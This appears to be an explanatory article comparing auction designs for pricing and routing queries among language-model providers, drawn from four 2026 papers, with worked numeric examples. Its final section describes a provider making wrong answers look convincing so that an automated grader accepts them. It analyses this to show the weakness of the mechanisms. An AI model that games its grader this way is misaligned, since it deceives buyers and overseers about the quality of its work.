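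The platform still has to find out each provider's quality, q. It can measure it, ask providers to predict it, or set a minimum level and let the providers that meet it compete on price.

### Too much compute when providers bill for it

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, propose a scoring auction to remove the incentive that billing by use gives providers to spend too much computation. In their example, a user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, and two providers charge 25% more than their costs:

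| Provider and compute | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's net value | Provider's profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1, low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.3125 | $1.0875 | $0.0625 | $1.15 |
| Provider 1, high | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |
| Provider 2, low | 50% | $0.50 | $0.625 | $0.375 | $0.125 | $0.50 |
| Provider 2, high | 95% | $10.00 | $12.50 | −$10.60 | $2.50 | −$8.10 |

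The user chooses Provider 1 in either mode, because Provider 2 can offer at most 37.5 cents of net value. Provider 1 therefore uses high compute, which earns it four times as much as the other mode. The extra 20 points of accuracy are worth 40 cents to the user but cost 75 cents to produce, so total surplus falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

In equilibrium, no provider can earn more by changing only its own compute. If users always pick the best value, the provider that can offer the most value serves everyone. It uses as much compute as it can while still offering more value than any rival could. Competition therefore limits the waste. For example, if Provider 2 could offer 60 cents of net value, Provider 1 would lose the user at high compute and would have to stay at low compute. Waste is limited this way only if at least one rival keeps a good offer open, even though it wins no customers.

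Artola Velasco and colleagues assume that quality "typically increases" with compute, which they formalise as quality never falling when compute rises. None of their proofs uses this assumption. Their equilibrium results rely instead on the assumption that more compute brings more profit per query.

The results therefore still apply when longer reasoning makes answers worse, as it does on some tasks, and the market can then do more harm. Suppose Provider 1's high mode cost 40 cents and got only 65% of answers right. The user would pay 50 cents and get 80 cents of net value, still more than Provider 2 offers. Provider 1 would earn 10 cents instead of 6.25, so it would choose the mode that costs more and is less accurate.

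### What an auction would change

In the proposed auction, each provider bids a quality and a price for a batch of similar queries. A provider does best by choosing the compute level at which the value of its answers most exceeds their cost, and bidding that cost as its price. This holds whether quality rises or falls with compute.

In the original example, both providers would use low compute, for scores of $1.15 and $0.50. Provider 1 would win and receive $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90. Total surplus would return to $1.15, but the user would keep only $0.50, which is $0.05 less than in the wasteful market. Provider 1's profit would rise from $0.25 to $0.65. The auction maximises total surplus, but most of it goes to the winner when the runner-up is weak.

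A provider could try to win by exaggerating its quality. In one version of the auction, the platform therefore grades the winner's actual answers, or a random sample of them, and bases the payment on the result. Suppose Provider 2 claims 95% accuracy at a price of 50 cents. Its score of $1.40 beats Provider 1's $1.15, but its answers are worth only $1.00. Its payment is that $1.00 minus Provider 1's score of $1.15, so it owes 15 cents on top of the 50 cents it has already spent.

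Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated both systems with recorded answers from nine small Llama and Qwen models. Providers chose how many answers to generate for each question, from 1 to 64, and a scoring model picked the best. Prices came from public listings, and the researchers assumed a 25% margin. These are the results on school maths, per thousand questions, depending on how well users recognise the best offer:

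| | Users choose poorly | Users choose fairly well | Users choose almost perfectly | Auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated per question | 32 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Price | $1.60 | $1.20 | $0.33 | $0.32 |
| Users' net value | $4.40 | $5.50 | $7.10 | $7.20 |
| Providers' profit | $0.32 | $0.25 | $0.07 | $0.18 |
| Total surplus | $4.70 | $5.80 | $7.20 | $7.30 |

In the middle case, which gives the headline result, better compute choices would have raised total surplus by 19%, so the market lost 16% of the surplus it could have produced. The auction raised total surplus by about 25% because it also sent every question to the best provider instead of splitting questions among several.

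Most of the waste in these simulations comes from users who can't tell which offer is best. When users choose almost perfectly, the market comes within 10 cents of the auction, so a good comparison service might do about as well as the auction. When a right answer is worth twice as much, these users do slightly better in the market than in the auction ($14.69 against $14.48).

The dollar amounts depend on how much a right answer is worth. Artola Velasco and colleagues give this value as 0.8 cents per percentage point of accuracy, but their results fit 0.8 cents per right answer.

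For three reasoning models, the inefficiency was only 0.6%. That figure is less reliable because the researchers sorted recorded answers by length instead of asking the models to reason for longer. They also dropped answers that were too long or had almost no reasoning, which removed about 40% of the school maths answers.

### Learning which providers are good enough

Many users would struggle to put a price on each point of accuracy. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, published in September, let the user set a minimum average score instead. Providers that meet it compete on cost alone. The platform doesn't know their quality in advance, and the providers don't know what the task will cost them, because that depends on how many tokens their models use. The auction works like this:

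1. Each provider serves one query at the maximum price.
2. The platform grades every answer and keeps an average for each provider. A provider stays eligible as long as its average plus a margin of error reaches the minimum.
3. Before each new query, every provider submits a bid.
4. If some eligible providers have served too few queries, one of them gets the query at the maximum price. Otherwise the lowest bid wins, after an adjustment that favours providers with a short record.
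5. The winner receives the highest amount it could have bid and still won, up to the maximum price.

The margin of error after m graded answers is

√( ln(2π²Nm² / 3δ) / 2m )

where N is the number of providers and δ the risk of error that the platform accepts. With four providers and a 5% risk, the margin is 28 percentage points after 100 answers, 10 after 1,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. A provider just below the minimum can therefore remain eligible for a long time.

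Rontogiannis and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of queries that go to the cheapest qualified provider approaches 100% as the number of queries grows. The average payment approaches the second-lowest average cost among qualified providers. Both results assume that each provider bids its average cost so far, which is the safest strategy for a provider that knows neither its rivals' costs nor how many queries remain. A provider that knows how many remain might gain a little by bidding differently, but the gain per query shrinks as the number of queries grows.

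No step infers quality from cost. The platform would exclude an expensive provider with bad answers and keep a cheap one with good answers.

The researchers tested the auction on 70,000 simulated queries, again with recorded answers from small models:

| | School maths (GSM8K) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | 4 |
| Minimum accuracy | 76.4% | 14.5% |
| Qualified providers | 3 | 2 |
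| Cheapest qualified model | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Its share of queries at the end | 96% | 97% |
| Average payment at the end, compared with its listed price | 51% higher | 10% lower |

The auction found the right provider both times, but slowly. On GPQA, one provider was 3.7 points below the minimum, and the platform needed about 11,000 queries to exclude it. That minimum is also below the 25% that guessing would score on a four-option test, so a provider could count as "reliable" without doing better than chance.

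The fixed price is the winner's own cost plus a margin, here 25%, while the auction price approaches the runner-up's cost. In the long run, users therefore pay more in the auction whenever the runner-up's cost exceeds the winner's by more than that margin.

On GPQA, a million queries cost the winner $43.00 and the runner-up $50.70. The runner-up's cost was below the winner's listed price of $53.80, so competition saved money. On school maths, the runner-up's cost was more than twice the winner's, so the winner could charge far more than its listed price and still be the cheapest qualified provider. Testing other providers at the maximum price also added to the bill. Without those test queries, the average payment would have been 37% above the listed price instead of 51%.

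The platform could cap each payment at the winner's listed price, but providers would then have a reason to raise their listed prices.

A minimum also gives no credit for quality above it. Suppose the minimum is 75%, one model gets 76% of queries right for 1.9 cents each, and another gets 95% right for 2 cents each. The first model wins because it is cheaper. But if a right answer is worth 20 cents to the buyer, the second model is worth 3.7 cents more per query after subtracting its extra cost.

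Both auctions are vulnerable to collusion, because a rival's bid sets the winner's payment. In the three-model example, if the expensive model's provider agreed not to bid, the payment to the new model's provider would rise from 5 cents to 9.

### What providers report in EA-RAM and STAR

The platform can grade an answer only after a provider has produced it. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auction, EA-RAM, in which each provider predicts its quality beforehand. For each query, providers report their cost and the probability that the platform's grader will accept their answer. The provider with the highest score wins, as long as that score is positive. The platform pays the winner V if the grader accepts the answer and nothing if not, and subtracts the runner-up's score in either case.

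In the three-model example, the new model's provider receives 20 − 13 = 7 cents for an accepted answer and owes 13 cents for a rejected one. If 90% of answers are accepted, it receives 5 cents per answer on average, the same as in the ordinary scoring auction. Because providers can owe money, the platform would need to collect a deposit from them.

EA-RAM gives providers an incentive to be truthful only about their score. A provider that expects to pass 90% of the time at a cost of 2 cents could instead report 95% and 3 cents. Both reports give a score of 16, so the outcome is the same. The platform can trust the score to reflect what the provider believes, but it can't publish the reported probability as an honest estimate of accuracy.

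The guarantee also assumes that a provider wouldn't change its prediction if it saw its rivals' scores. But a provider that saw low scores from everyone else might conclude that the question is harder than it looks. If this could shift its prediction by at most δ, it could gain at most V × δ by misreporting. When a right answer is worth 20 cents and the shift is at most five percentage points, the most it could gain is 1 cent.

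Chen and colleagues tested EA-RAM on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On six benchmarks, EA-RAM's average quality across a range of costs was 0.03 to 3 points higher than the best centralised router's. But the researchers trained the providers' prediction software themselves, so the test doesn't show that real providers know more about their models than a router does, or that they would bid honestly.

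*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses jobs made of several connected tasks, such as planning, editing and checking a program. Giving one task to a cheaper provider can raise the total cost, because the new provider has to read the whole history without a cache. The paper's auction, STAR, therefore assigns all the tasks together. Each provider reports only its cost per unit of work. The platform already knows how much work each assignment involves and which providers can do each task.

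STAR pays for each unit of work at the highest cost the provider could have reported and still received that unit. Suppose a provider's cost is 2 cents per unit. It would get ten units if it reported up to 3 cents, four units if it reported between 3 and 5, and none above that. If it reports its true cost, it receives 3 cents each for six units and 5 cents each for the other four, or 38 cents in total. If it reported 4 cents instead, it would get only four units at 5 cents each, and its profit would fall from 18 cents to 12.

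STAR doesn't always choose the cheapest assignment. It replaces each reported cost c with a *virtual cost*:

c + F(c)/f(c)

where F(c) is the probability that the provider's cost is at most c, and f is the corresponding density. If the platform considers every cost between a and d equally likely, the virtual cost is 2c − a.

A provider with a cost of 3 cents and a likely range of 1 to 5 then has a virtual cost of 5. One with a cost of 3.5 cents and a range of 3 to 5 has a virtual cost of 4, so it gets the work even though its actual cost is higher. The risk of losing work this way reduces the profit that low-cost providers can make.

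In simulations with very different cost distributions, STAR cut the user's payments by 27% compared with a truthful auction that used the reported costs directly, although the work itself cost 15% more. With uniform distributions, STAR saved the user between 1.5% and 3.3%, and the savings could have been due to chance in 22 of 24 settings. All the workflows and costs were synthetic.

| Auction | What the provider reports | How quality enters | What truthfulness covers |
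|---|---|---|---|
| Artola Velasco and colleagues | Quality and price | Part of the score, and graded afterwards in one version | The combined score, if the platform grades the answers |
| Rontogiannis and colleagues | Estimated average cost | A minimum that the platform checks by grading | The cost estimate, for a provider that plans for the worst case |
| Chen and colleagues (EA-RAM) | Chance of passing, and cost | Part of the score, and graded afterwards | The combined score, given the assumption about beliefs |
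| Liu and colleagues (STAR) | Cost per unit of work | A public list of capable providers | The cost, whatever the other providers report |

### What would fail if an auction inferred quality from cost

None of these four auctions assumes that providers with higher costs give better answers. *Test-Time Compute Games* comes closest, assuming that a single provider's quality never falls as it uses more compute, but its proofs don't rely on this. STAR's proofs don't rely on a link between cost and quality either, but some of its simulations include one by sorting providers into three tiers of capability, with typical costs in the ratio 1 to 5 to 25.

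An auction that relied on a link between cost and quality could underrate a new model. Suppose a platform can't measure quality, so it estimates it from cost as 35% plus 15 percentage points for each cent. This is right for the cheap model (1 cent, 50%) and the expensive one (3 cents, 80%). But the new model costs 2 cents, so the platform estimates its quality at 65% when it is actually 90%.

**Truthfulness** fails if the platform uses the cost that providers report. With a right answer worth 20 cents, a reported cost of b cents gives a score of

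20 × (0.35 + 0.15b) − b = 7 + 2b

A higher reported cost now raises a provider's score, so every provider exaggerates its costs. Providers would do this even if the formula were right for all three models.

A different payment rule can't solve this if payments depend only on the reports. Let x be the share of work that a provider gets and P its payment, and take a low cost l and a high cost h. For honesty to be the best choice at both costs, we need

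P(l) − l × x(l) ≥ P(h) − l × x(h)

P(h) − h × x(h) ≥ P(l) − h × x(l)

Adding the two inequalities and simplifying gives (h − l) × (x(l) − x(h)) ≥ 0. A truthful auction therefore can't give a provider more work for reporting a higher cost. The platform could avoid this limit by grading the answers and paying for results, but then it wouldn't need to infer quality from cost.

The auction is not efficient if the platform bases its estimates on something that providers can't change during the auction, such as last month's listed prices. Suppose those prices lead to the same three estimates. Providers still do best by bidding their true costs, but the estimated scores are 9 cents for the cheap model, 11 for the new one and 13 for the expensive one. The expensive model wins, and its provider receives 16 − 11 = 5 cents. Total surplus is 13 cents instead of 16, and the buyer keeps 11 instead of 13.

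If a rating mistake doesn't affect who wins, it changes only the payment. If the platform rated the new model correctly but rated the expensive one 70% instead of 80%, the new model would still win. The runner-up's score would fall from 13 to 11, so the buyer would pay 7 cents instead of 5.

STAR has the second weakness if the platform uses price to decide which providers are capable. Providers would still report their true costs, but the platform would exclude cheap models from difficult tasks, even those they could do.

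### Graders that make mistakes or can be fooled

Measuring quality avoids these problems only if the grader is accurate. Random errors that cancel out do little harm to a provider that serves many queries, because its average payment stays the same, but errors in one direction are more serious.

If a grader accepts every right answer and half of the wrong ones, the cheap model passes 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the new model 95% instead of 90%. The difference between their scores shrinks from 7 cents to 3. If the grader accepted more than 87.5% of wrong answers, the cheap model would score higher than the new one. A lenient grader raises the scores of less accurate models more, because they give more wrong answers that it can accept.

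The buyer can also lose money. If the new model's provider is the only bidder in EA-RAM, it receives the full 20 cents for every accepted answer. With the same lenient grader, the buyer pays 19 cents on average for answers worth 18 cents. Chen and colleagues show that the buyer can expect not to lose money if the grader is strict enough on average, or if the runner-up's score is high enough to cover the grader's errors.

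The new model can also lose to a provider that deliberately fools the grader. Suppose the cheap model's provider spends an extra cent per answer on making its answers look convincing, and the grader then accepts all of them. Its score is 20 − 2 = 18 cents, which beats the new model's 16. It receives 4 cents per answer, and the buyer keeps 6 cents instead of 13, because half the answers are still wrong. Truthful bidding doesn't prevent this. The provider reported its cost and its chance of passing truthfully, but the score depends on whether the grader accepts the answers, not on whether they are correct.

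More data doesn't help either, because the platform that Rontogiannis and colleagues propose would just estimate an inflated average more precisely. They also describe a version with several scores, each with its own minimum, which might be harder to game if the scores have different weaknesses. A platform could also have people check a random sample of accepted answers.

Chen and colleagues tested EA-RAM with a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as an imperfect judge on maths and programming tasks. They combined the judge's score with the correct result, giving the judge a weight between 0 and 1, and accepted any answer with a combined score of at least 0.5. EA-RAM lost less surplus than the other methods at every weight.

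However, if the judge's scores also run from 0 to 1, the judge can't change any verdict while its weight is below one half. A wrong answer would score below 0.5 even if the judge gave it a 1, and a right answer would score above 0.5 even if the judge gave it a 0. Only the higher weights therefore test the effect of a noisy judge, and none of the simulated providers tried to fool it.
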